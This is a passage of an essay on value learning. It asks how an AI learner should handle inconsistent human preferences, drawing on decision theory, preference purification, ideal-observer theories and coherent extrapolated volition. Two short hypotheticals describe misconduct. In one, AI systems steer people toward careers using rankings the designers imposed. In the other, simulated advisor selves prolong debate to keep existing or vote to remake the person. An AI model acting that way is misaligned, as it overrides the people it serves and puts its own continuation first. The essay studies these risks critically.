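Savage had to make such a decision about himself. At first he preferred gambles 1 and 4. After laying out the tickets, he asked himself whether he would exchange $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found he would not, so he changed his answer to the second pair and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they note that his axioms didn't require him to trust this third preference over the other two. Someone else could have kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

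### Violations that may not be errors

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that breaking the rules is even a reliable sign that something is wrong, because some options may not be comparable. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either.

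Adding a small bonus can test whether the two options are exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in the new country would make moving better. If she still can't decide, the options were not equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experimental evidence that people have such gaps.

Forcing her to choose can produce a cycle. On Monday she picks staying over moving with the higher salary. On Tuesday she picks moving with the lower salary over staying. She also prefers the higher salary to the lower one, which completes the cycle. She hasn't misjudged anything, but the learner has mistakenly recorded her picks as preferences.

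Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for completeness. If someone has no preference between staying and moving, a series of swaps could take her from the better-paid move to staying, and then from staying to the worse-paid move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. They add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. These theorists require only that a person's missing preferences could be filled in so that the other rules are satisfied.

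This is a good reason to treat completeness differently from the other rules. A learner should let people answer "I can't compare these", keep that answer separate from "these are equally good", and check only the definite preferences for cycles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a range, or with separate scores for separate values, so that the model can represent options that a person can't compare.

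Preferences can also depend on context for good reasons. People have different goals and obligations as parents and as employees, so a woman may rank an evening at home above an evening at the office in one role and below it in the other. She has contradicted herself only if the options count as the same in both roles. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory cannot settle whether they do. A diner who wants "the cake at the front" but not "the cake at the back" is inconsistent only if the two cakes count as the same thing.

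Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Without some such limit on what counts as a different outcome, no choice could ever violate a rule, because one could always explain it with something like the greedy account of the patient. But to apply the limit, the learner has to know which differences a rational person may care about, and that takes another normative assumption. The assumption is easy to accept for the leaflet, because hardly anyone would claim to care about its wording for its own sake. It would be harder to say whether "surgery" and "treatment A" are the same option when they have the same statistics.

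In other cases people may have no preference until someone asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people construct preferences from more basic values. They propose modelling this in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs these values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A patient who has never thought about radiation has to weigh immediate survival against long-term survival while the doctor waits. If the leaflet's wording affects how she weighs them, her two answers come from different weighings, and she may have had no earlier preference that either answer could misreport.

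Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, give a related example called preference reversal. We can find out which of two options a person prefers by asking them to choose between the two, or by asking how much money each is worth to them. For some pairs of options, the two methods produce systematically different answers, and neither is obviously biased.

The rules can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A cycle among three brands of coffee is probably a slip or a sign of indifference, but one among three careers could easily reflect options that the person can't compare. A learner should therefore be slower to discount the reports about careers.

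### Purified preferences and the inner rational agent

Behavioural economists study how real choices depart from the rules, and many of them respond to violations with preference purification. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have shown had they reasoned without error. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, the authors of *Nudge*, want policies to make people better off by their own judgement. As evidence of that judgement, they look to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. (Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would instead drop choices that people made under suspect conditions.)

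Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed a version for medicine. A physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about health risks. The patient's answers break the rules of expected utility theory, so the physician first fits a model that allows for two departures from the theory, distorting probabilities and giving losses more weight than gains. She then sets the parameters for both to their unbiased values and chooses the treatment the corrected model favors. This would produce the definite answer a value learner needs, even from inconsistent reports.

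Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell prevents it from acting on them. They think the method only makes sense if people are like that, and they find no psychological evidence that people are, though they don't accuse economists of believing it literally.

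Joe, for example, chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Psychologists can explain this by how the display directs his attention, which affects how much weight he gives to pleasure and health. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. The economists also haven't described the error-free reasoning that would supposedly produce Joe's true preference.

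Infante and colleagues object to identifying the inner agent with psychologists' System 2, the slow and reflective part of the mind, and the shell with System 1, the fast and automatic part. They argue that System 2 evolved later, as an addition to System 1, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

They also imagine a being called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine how much health is worth compared with enjoyment. If they don't, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking whatever food is at the front of the counter, as Joe does.

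The medical method has a similar problem. It attributes the common answers to Allais's gambles to a distortion of probability, in which the step from 99% to 100% feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%, and it corrects for this. But the experimenters tell people the probabilities, and people would presumably repeat them correctly if asked, so behaving as if they had false beliefs doesn't show that they have them.

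### Hausman's reply

Infante and colleagues had criticised the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman for his qualified support for purification. Hausman denied that purification needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that Joe prefers fruit. He also suggested that experimenters could find out people's preferences by presenting options without bias.

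Infante and colleagues answered that Joe may also value small pleasures and think there is a place in life for spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that too. Purifying his preferences requires assuming that Joe reasons correctly at the mirror but not in the cafeteria. Asking him which is his true self doesn't solve the problem, because his answer may depend on where he is. Preference reversal also suggests that there may be no unbiased way to present the options.

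Hausman is right about some cases. We don't need a theory of an inner agent to see that the Milan students who miscounted the deaths made a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept similar cases, such as customers who buy electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff. But when someone's values conflict, their regret is just another preference report, and Infante and colleagues have the stronger argument.

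### How much of this applies to value learning

The formal work on value learning also divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which are much like the inner agent and its shell. When designers also assume that each treatment has one score, whatever the leaflet says, they assume she has a complete ranking that doesn't depend on context. The critique therefore applies to any learner that treats the fitted scores as preferences already in her mind.

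A learner can still correct some answers. If something specific gets in the way of sound reasoning, such as confusing running totals, one can remove it and see whether the answers converge. In Milan the two groups' answers nearly converged, which suggests that most of the students had a fairly stable preference once they understood the question. If the groups had stayed as far apart as before, it would have been more plausible that many of the students had no settled preference to recover.

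Sometimes a system must act even though a person's preferences are inconsistent. For the physician with the unconscious patient, Infante and colleagues would accept "regularisation", adjusting inconsistent data to fit the model the decision-maker needs. They compare it to an economist whose model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home, and who has to pick an address for someone with two. The choice is partly arbitrary, but harmless as long as nobody treats it as evidence of where the person really lives.

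The calculation may be the same as in purification, but the physician should treat the result differently. If she knows that she filled in part of the patient's ranking herself, she has a reason to ask him when he wakes up. If she believes that she has recovered his true preferences, she may overrule him when he disagrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that AI systems might similarly steer people towards particular careers because the designers had programmed a ranking where the people had none.

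## Whether an ideal observer can supply the standard

People often explain a bad decision by saying they would have chosen better with more information or more sleep. Some philosophers similarly define value as what a suitably idealised judge would approve of. A learner could apply this definition by discounting a report to the extent that an idealised judge would not make it.

Suppose a patient reads the mortality figures and chooses radiation. The learner estimates the probability that an idealised judge would also choose radiation for her, and gives her answer that weight. If there is a 90% chance that the judge would choose surgery instead, her answer gets a weight of 0.1. This rule could decide between two conflicting answers, which the rules of rational preference cannot do, but it requires someone to describe the judge first.

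### Firth's ideal observer

Philosophers call theories of this kind response-dependent. As Vallentyne explains in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), they identify a property with a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. A tomato is red, for example, if it would look red to people with normal sight in good light.

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a theory like this for ethics. To call an act right, in his view, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He gave the observer six characteristics:

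- Omniscience: the observer knows all the non-moral facts.
- Omnipercipience: the observer can imagine all of those facts vividly, including what each consequence would be like for the people it affects.
- Disinterestedness: the observer has no stake in any particular person or thing.
- Dispassionateness: the observer is free of emotions such as jealousy and personal hatred.
- Consistency: the observer reacts in the same way to the same case.
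- Normality: in every other respect the observer is like an ordinary person.

Firth left moral facts out of the first condition because his definition of rightness would be circular if the observer had to know which acts were right.

Richard Brandt gave a shorter version in 1959, in which one thing is better than another if anyone who was "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind" and otherwise normal would prefer it. Supporters of these theories don't usually claim that such observers exist. Courts also use a hypothetical person as a standard when they ask what a reasonable person would have done.

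### Ideal advisors

A judge with no stake in anyone's life suits moral questions better than personal ones. A patient who wants to know which treatment is better for her has more reason to consult an improved version of herself, which philosophers call an ideal advisor.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why the improvement seems necessary. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Someone else has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want it, but would love it. In both cases, what the person would want if she knew more is a better guide to her good than what she wants now.

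In a 1979 book, Brandt defended the theory that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the desires she would have if she were fully informed. Sunstein and Thaler's standard for nudges has the same structure.

Copying the informed person's desires leads to odd results, though. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who compared these theories with proposals for AI, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up. A learner that copied fully informed desires would also discount a patient's request for a second opinion, because a patient who knew everything would not need one.

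Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by defining a person's good as what her informed self would want her actual self to want. The informed self knows that the actual patient is ignorant and can advise her to get the second opinion.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, wrote a version for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. According to a reference page of the same name on the online forum LessWrong, the system would predict what an idealised version of every person would want and keep the desires that converge.

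| Version | Who judges | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any ideal observer | The observer's reaction |
| Brandt, 1979 | The person, fully informed | What she would want |
| Railton | The person, fully informed | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone, with more knowledge and more time together | The wishes on which they converge |

LessWrong illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for the wrong one of two boxes. Anyone who knows that the diamond is in box B can conclude that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky later gave a similar example, in which someone is about to drink a glass of bleach that she takes for water, and described how a system could deal with it:

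1. Build a model that accurately predicts her decisions. It predicts that she will drink the bleach.
2. Separate her values from her beliefs within the model.
3. Replace her beliefs with the system's more accurate ones.
4. Run the model again. It now predicts that she will ask for water.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the second step is impossible from behaviour alone. If the system wrongly infers that she values drinking from that particular glass, better beliefs will not save her. So idealisation can't replace the normative assumptions a learner needs. It has to start with some, and it adds more, because someone must decide which changes make a judge better.

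### Following the conditions one at a time

To build such a judge, engineers would have to treat each condition as an instruction. The first is to supply the facts, so they would have to decide which facts to include. Firth's observer knows all of them, but judging a theft on Earth doesn't require knowing the geology of another solar system. The patient clearly needs the five-year survival rates. It is less clear that she needs to watch a film of an operation, though the film would be accurate and might well change her mind.

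The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether reading it would inform her or brainwash her, and she can't settle that from the facts in the novel.

Some philosophers ask less of the judge. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the judge have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that the judge imagine the options accurately. These weaker requirements are enough for some of the cases that matter most to a learner, such as that of the Milan students, who needed only to have their addition corrected.

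The order in which the judge learns the facts may matter as well. People encounter books, friends and arguments one after another, and the early ones affect how people respond to the later ones. Even a patient who eventually reads both leaflets has to read one of them first. Firth avoids this by having the observer see everything at once, but no human has ever done that, so we have no basis for predicting how the observer would react. Linda Zagzebski makes the related argument that anyone can try to be impartial, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how one would then respond.

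Firth's ideal observer is also impartial. Suppose a father would rather pay for his own daughter's treatment than for the treatment of two strangers' children. The observer has no particular attachment to the girl, so a learner that copied the observer's preferences would discount the father's. That might be right for deciding how a public hospital should spend its money. But the father's answer is still good evidence of what he values, because loving one's daughter more than strangers isn't a mistake.

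A defender of Firth could reply that an impartial observer might approve of parents who favour their own children, since children generally do better when someone loves them in particular. This reply is fair, but the learner must then distinguish what the observer would want from what the observer would approve of other people wanting. When learning what someone values, it is simpler to drop impartiality, as Brandt's later theory and Railton's do, and consult the father's informed self, who still loves his daughter.

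Requiring the ideal observer to be calm seems harmless at first. In Carlsmith's example, Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't bring himself to do it, but he would want himself to if he could step back and reflect. His fear keeps him from something he clearly cares about.

The patient choosing between surgery and radiation can see from the figures how many patients die at each stage, but not how much worse it is to die next week than in three years. Her dread of dying on the operating table may be the best evidence of how much that difference matters to her, and a judge without that dread would have to weigh the deaths in some other way. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, goes further and argues that the ideal judge must be passionate, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions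 within human grasp.

A better instruction might be to make the judge calm enough to take in the facts and finish a line of thought. It would apply to a patient too panicked to read the leaflet, but not to one who has read it and is still afraid.

Consistency adds little, because a judge can make inconsistent preferences consistent in several ways. The last condition, "otherwise normal", matters much more than it appears to, because it requires the judge to have an ordinary human psychology. Without it, a judge could be informed, impartial, calm and consistent and still care only about paperclips.

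But ordinary human psychology includes the framing effect, even in physicians. If "normal" means typical, the judge keeps every common bias that the other conditions don't remove. The judge might also discount the reports of a woman who wants far more solitude than most people, because a typical person would be lonely. If "normal" means "working properly", someone has to define that.

### The dilemma of specification

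Theorists can respond to these problems by describing the ideal observer in more detail, or by requiring the observer to have whatever traits would make its judgments correct. An observer may meet the detailed conditions and still be one nobody should trust. The second approach guarantees a good observer, but a learner can't apply it without already knowing which judgments are correct.

This dilemma goes back to Crispin Wright's work on response-dependence, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. Wright begins with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. They disagree about whether the gods love the acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, an ideal judge might choose surgery because it is better for the patient, or surgery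 might be better for her because the judge would choose it.

Wright asks when the second kind of explanation could be right. For colour he uses this formula:

If conditions are optimal, then (x is red if and only if the observer judges that x is red)

Wright's formula puts the conditions first because of a problem that Mark Johnston raised. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. When someone turns on the light to judge its colour, it turns green. The formula avoids this problem by covering only things that are already in good light. Informing a patient may change her values in the same way, but the formula is less help here because no actual patient is ever in optimal conditions. It therefore doesn't apply to the person the learner is trying to understand.

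Wright also sets four tests for the formula:

- Anyone who understands the concept can see that the formula is true, without an investigation.
- The conditions are substantial, which rules out phrases like "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
- The conditions don't presuppose any facts of the kind that the judgements are meant to settle.
- Nothing explains the match better than the idea that the judgements settle the facts. (People are very reliable about their own pain, for example, but because they feel it, not because judging makes it so.)

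For colour, one can check whether an observer is ideal without knowing what colour the object is. The observer needs normal eyesight, attention, a clear view, and light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day.

For morality, Wright considers whether a remark was culpably insensitive. The judge must examine the speaker's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay full attention. A callous person could do all that and still see nothing wrong with the remark. Wright therefore adds that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. But who counts as suitable is itself a moral question, so the conditions now presuppose moral facts. They also come close to guaranteeing a correct judgement, so they are no longer substantial.

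Yudkowsky makes the same point about programming. Someone who asks how to write a chess program learns nothing from being told that a good move is wise, well-informed and won't turn out to be bad. The programmer needs a test that a computer can run to recognize a winning position.

The dilemma is less severe for personal values, because an ideal advisor doesn't have to be a good person. The advisor only has to be the patient with certain changes, and some changes, such as correcting her arithmetic, are easy to specify without knowing which treatment is better. But the dilemma returns if the advisor must also be free of bias. An engineer can identify a biased thermometer by comparing it with the real temperature, but if a person's values are whatever her unbiased self would want, there is no independent standard to compare her preferences with.

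Wright's discussion of intentions suggests a partial solution. A person knows what she intends only if she isn't deceiving herself, and nobody can list all the ways people do that. Wright proposes presuming that she isn't unless there is evidence that she is, such as a conflict between what she says she intends and what she does. A learner could treat preference reports the same way, believing each one until it finds a specific reason to doubt it. It would still need to know what counts as a reason for doubt, but it would not need a complete description of a perfect judge.

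### Comparing whole lives

Several philosophers have argued that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Sobel himself made one of the best-known arguments in 1994:

1. To say which life is best for a person, the advisor has to know what each possible life would be like for her.
2. Some experiences can't be known from descriptions. One has to live them.
3. Having one experience can make another impossible. A person can't find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after one of them the others are no longer first kisses.
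4. So the advisor would have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and remember them all at the end.
5. But remembering a quiet life among a thousand others is not much like living it. Its appeal may have depended on not knowing the others.

Sobel added that the process might drive the advisor mad. Even a sane advisor might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, as someone might feel about her own future after a serious brain injury. A person also has a different informed self at every age, and these selves may give conflicting advice.

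Don Loeb raised more practical difficulties in 1995. Learning enough would take many lifetimes, and the advisor's judgements would keep changing as more information came in. Limiting the advisor to the science of the person's own day would make what is good for her depend on when she was born.

Some replies deny that the advisor needs perfect knowledge. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs, using points to settle ties and cycles, and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People rank flavours of ice cream this way. Anton Tupa doubts that an advisor must live a life to judge it, since knowing what something feels like is different from knowing how good it is. Many comparisons are also easy. One critic of Sobel's argument points out that a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings from angry baboons.

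Muehlhauser and Williamson answer Sobel by proposing a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system simulates many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then vote on her choices and trade with one another. If three of a patient's five selves mildly favour surgery and two strongly favour radiation, the two might win the vote for radiation by letting the other three decide where she recovers.

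The parliament lets several selves disagree without choosing one of them in advance, and none of them has to forget anything. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that other difficulties remain. No member can compare all the lives, because each has lived only one. If most paths lead to madness, members chosen at random will mostly be mad. Detailed simulations of people might also be able to suffer.

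The members might not serve the person they came from, either. They could prolong the debate to keep existing, or vote for whatever would make her more like themselves. The designers must also choose the voting rule, because majority voting can end in a cycle, as it did for Ann, Ben and Cal.

Yudkowsky offers a different reply to the worry that the advisor would want the actual person dead. He thinks the wish would come from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains and losses relative to one's own position, with losses weighing about twice as much as gains. A corrected advisor would judge the outcomes themselves and would know that the actual person would enjoy even small improvements. This seems right in this case, but Yudkowsky has to decide that the habit is a bias before anyone consults the advisor, so he can't use the advisor to show that it is a bias.

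### Whether the advisor has authority

Even if full information were possible, the person who had it might be too different from the actual person to speak for her, as Connie Rosati argued in 1995. A patient who knew every fact about every life open to her would have a different character and different concerns, and the actual patient might reasonably ask why she should listen to her informed self. Railton himself wanted to avoid an account of a person's good that she would find "intolerably alienating".

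Carlsmith takes this further by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can only explain that the result is a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, but he can't tell whether this other version of himself has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

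Less exotic changes, such as education, raise the same doubt. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, could end up empty. Enough education might turn someone like the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, but that would not show that wanting to be chief was a mistake.

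Rosati's critics reply that people often welcome what new information does to their desires. In Sobel's example, someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it has no reason to feel alienated from it just because she doesn't want it now. Visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes where to eat and don't regard the answers as an imposition.

These replies work well for small changes. The visitor can follow the advice, taste the food and see that the advice was good, but Carlsmith can't check the mirrors this way. He says he would put more trust in a ghost of himself that could go anywhere in space and time, with unlimited patience but hardly more intelligence than he has. A learner could likewise make only changes whose results the person could understand. It would correct fewer mistakes but be less likely to replace their values with someone else's.

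### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should want to improve those desires first. He compared this with reading a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be correct, and a new battery could not make it more accurate.

Likewise, improving the patient's judgement makes sense if there is an independent fact about which treatment is better for her. But then her judgement only tracks the fact and doesn't create it, and the theory has left out what makes the treatment better. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised desires give the right answers. He objects that adding conditions until the answers come out right is ad hoc. (He makes an exception for theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary concept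 of value.)

Sobel replies that there are independent facts, but they are about what the options are like, not which is better. To find out which ice cream she likes best, a careful tester would cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she was equally hungry each time. These precautions help her taste what each flavour is actually like, and she doesn't need to know her favourite in advance to take them.

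Sobel argues that a desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. The Milan students fit this description. A student who thought that surgery killed 108 people in every 100 was not rejecting the real operation. The learner can discount that student's answer without taking a view on whether surgery is better.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only the conditions of accurate information and vivid imagination. It doesn't explain why the judge should be impartial, or why a calm wish should outrank an anxious one when both rest on the same accurate picture. Sobel also doesn't claim to have answered the earlier objections to full information, including his own, although he still thinks that theories based on informed desires are the most plausible available.

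Donald Hubin's simpler proposal is to keep what the person actually wants for its own sake and correct only her beliefs about how to get it. If the patient wants to live as long as possible and has misread the figures, the learner can correct the misreading without imagining another person. But she may also care about avoiding an early death, and correcting her beliefs won't show how much she cares about that.

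### Too many possible judges

Carlsmith's main objection is that there are many ways to idealise a person and no fact determines which is right. He contrasts people with a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written on a particular line of its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that this line stayed the same. People have no such line, because their beliefs, habits and values are tangled together. The idealisation itself has to produce definite values from the tangle, so engineers can't choose an idealisation by checking that it preserves those values.

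He considers three ways of choosing. The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it. The most promising candidate seems to be giving her full information, but this can leave conflicts between her values unresolved, as it did for SuperReasoner.

The second option is to use the idealisation procedure that the person herself prefers. However, she may not have a settled preference, and her answer may depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. This method also gives special status to her views about idealisation. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she did not want this. Most people would side with her wish, but it is also a desire, and giving it priority because it is about the other desire requires a further assumption.

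The third option is to use the procedure that her idealised self would choose. That is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle it by voting under the best rule. Requiring the idealised self to approve of how she came about would not help, since someone brainwashed by a machine into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

More checking doesn't obviously solve the problem. If ten copies of a person spend a thousand years reviewing each step of her reasoning, one can still ask why ten copies are enough, or why nobody is reviewing the reviewers.

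For a learner, the problem is how to weight different procedures for idealising a person. Suppose three plausible procedures give a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance that the idealised patient would choose surgery. If the learner weights them equally, the average is 50%, and it has learned nothing from the idealisation. If it gives 80% of the weight to the first and 10% to each of the others, the average is 78%, so the designers' choice of weights determines the result.

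Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, and that partial agreement would still be useful. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can be confident that doing either would be a mistake for him. A reader of his essay points out that the appeal of gambling on convergence depends on how sure people are of their values. People who are very unsure have a lot to gain from trusting some process of reflection, but people with firm convictions could lose something they care about to a fairly arbitrary process.

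Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better understood as candidate advisors. A person can listen to them, but she has to decide which to trust, and that decision partly creates her values.

### A definition or a guide

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that coherent extrapolated volition has a different job from the philosophical theories. Ideal-advisor theorists usually want to say what it is for something to be good for a person. Yudkowsky wants a method by which an AI system can find out, with reasonable accuracy, what people value. Wei Dai's suggestion that a system learn values from lives in which people reflect as they would wish to is also a method of this kind. The objections affect the two uses differently:

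| Objection | As a definition of value | As a guide to better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wright: the conditions are either inadequate or circular | Serious | Mild, because conditions that usually help are enough |
| Sobel and Loeb: nobody can compare every life | Serious | Mild, because the learner rarely needs to compare them all |
| Rosati: the advisor may lack authority | Serious | A reason to keep the changes small |
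| Enoch: idealising has no rationale | Serious for conditions that Sobel's reply doesn't cover | None, because a guide is meant to track something else |
| Carlsmith: no fact picks out one idealisation | Serious | Serious wherever plausible idealisations disagree |

Treating the ideal observer as a guide to the patient's preferences is clearly more defensible, but it works only if there is a preference to find. When a report rests on a false belief, the learner can check the belief against the world. When two of the patient's values conflict, however, she may have no settled preference, and the observer's judgment would then differ from hers without being more accurate.

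So a learner has good reason to use the idealised judge to correct mistakes about facts, but very little reason to use it to settle conflicts between values. It could simulate versions of the patient with her arithmetic corrected, with both leaflets in front of her, and after a night's sleep. If nearly all of these versions choose surgery, it can discount the answer she gave after misreading the mortality figures. If they split between surgery and radiation, it should keep her answer at full weight and show her why they disagree.

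## Asking people whether they would revise the judgement

In ordinary life, people often check whether a judgement was a mistake by pointing out the flaw and seeing whether the person revises the judgement. For example, a shopper might pick the larger box because it looks cheaper, and a friend might show her the price per kilo. If she puts the box back, her choice was a mistake. If she keeps it because her children want the toy inside, her friend has learned something about what she values. The actual person decides in this revision test, so the test needs no imaginary judge.

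The test can also show which of two conflicting answers to discount, which the rules of rational preference leave open. If a patient sees her conflicting answers about surgery and radiation together and withdraws one, the learner knows to discount the one she withdrew.

### Gilboa's definition

In 2010, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa used this test to define rationality. As Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a choice is irrational for a person if she would change it once she understood the rule it breaks and what her choices imply, and rational for her if she would stand by it.

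The definition is subjective, because the same choice can be irrational for one person and rational for another. Savage came to see his first answers to Allais's problem as a mistake, so they were irrational for him. Allais thought the same answers were reasonable, so they would have been rational for him if he had given them.

This test suits a learner that wants to know what a particular person values. But Gilboa notes that it also counts someone as rational if she keeps breaking a rule only because she didn't understand the explanation. A Milan student who could not see what was wrong with 108 deaths among 100 patients would still want the treatment that saves more people. A learner should therefore treat revision as evidence of a mistake rather than the definition of one.

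The test also depends on what people regard as a flaw. Armstrong compares three situations in which a buyer's offer changes. In the first, the buyer has just heard a random number, and almost everyone calls the effect a bias. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted the buyer. In the third, the exchange will be broadcast to the world, and Armstrong thinks that offering less to a rude seller is then perfectly rational. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. When a learner shows someone that her answers differ and she decides whether to revise them, she is judging whether the thing that changed between them matters to her.

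### Arguments for and against Savage's rule

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran an early version of the test in 1974 to see whether people would accept Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle, a close relative of independence, is that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose. The 29 subjects made hypothetical choices like Allais's, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle.

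The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment for real money with 147 subjects at a German university. Subjects who had broken the principle read Savage's argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

| First choices | Subjects | Switched after the opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Followed the principle | 87 | 33 (38%) |

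The switches cancelled out, so 61 people broke the principle the second time. At first, similar numbers had broken it in the direction that Allais defended and in the opposite direction, which nobody defends. But the second time, 50 people broke it in Allais's direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

If the researchers had shown everyone only Savage's argument, they might have concluded that most violations were mistakes. If they had shown only Allais's argument, they would have found that more than a third of the people who followed the principle were mistaken. A learner that presents the argument for only one side will find mistakes mainly among people who chose the other.

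### Choosing rules before gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid arguing with people at all. They let their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, supply the rule themselves. The experiment had three stages:

1. Subjects saw 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six were standard rules of rational preference, six were the opposites of those rules, and six were meaningless.
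2. They answered 33 questions about gambles, which the researchers had picked to tempt people into breaking the standard rules.
3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and the choices on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine what a subject earned. The opposite rules were a check on people's motives. One of them, for example, gave C to anyone who preferred A to B and B to C. Subjects who selected rules just to please the experimenter or save effort would have selected these too. Overall, subjects selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time.

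Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not selected it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The table shows what people did about the conflicts. (A few did something else, so the rows don't all add up to 100%.)

| Rule selected and then broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
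|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A from A and B if you choose it from A, B and C | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a shared outcome, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with better odds | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
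| All opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim this for violations in general. Their shorter online follow-up with 500 people, which used only independence and its opposite, supports this caution. When people had broken the rule they selected, 31% changed their choices to fit independence, and 31% changed them to fit its opposite.

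### Weaker support

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled all the conflicts, which gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to rules with many questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this where they could and looked at each rule separately. People were reliably more willing to change their choices to follow the real rule than to follow its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (the first rule in the table).

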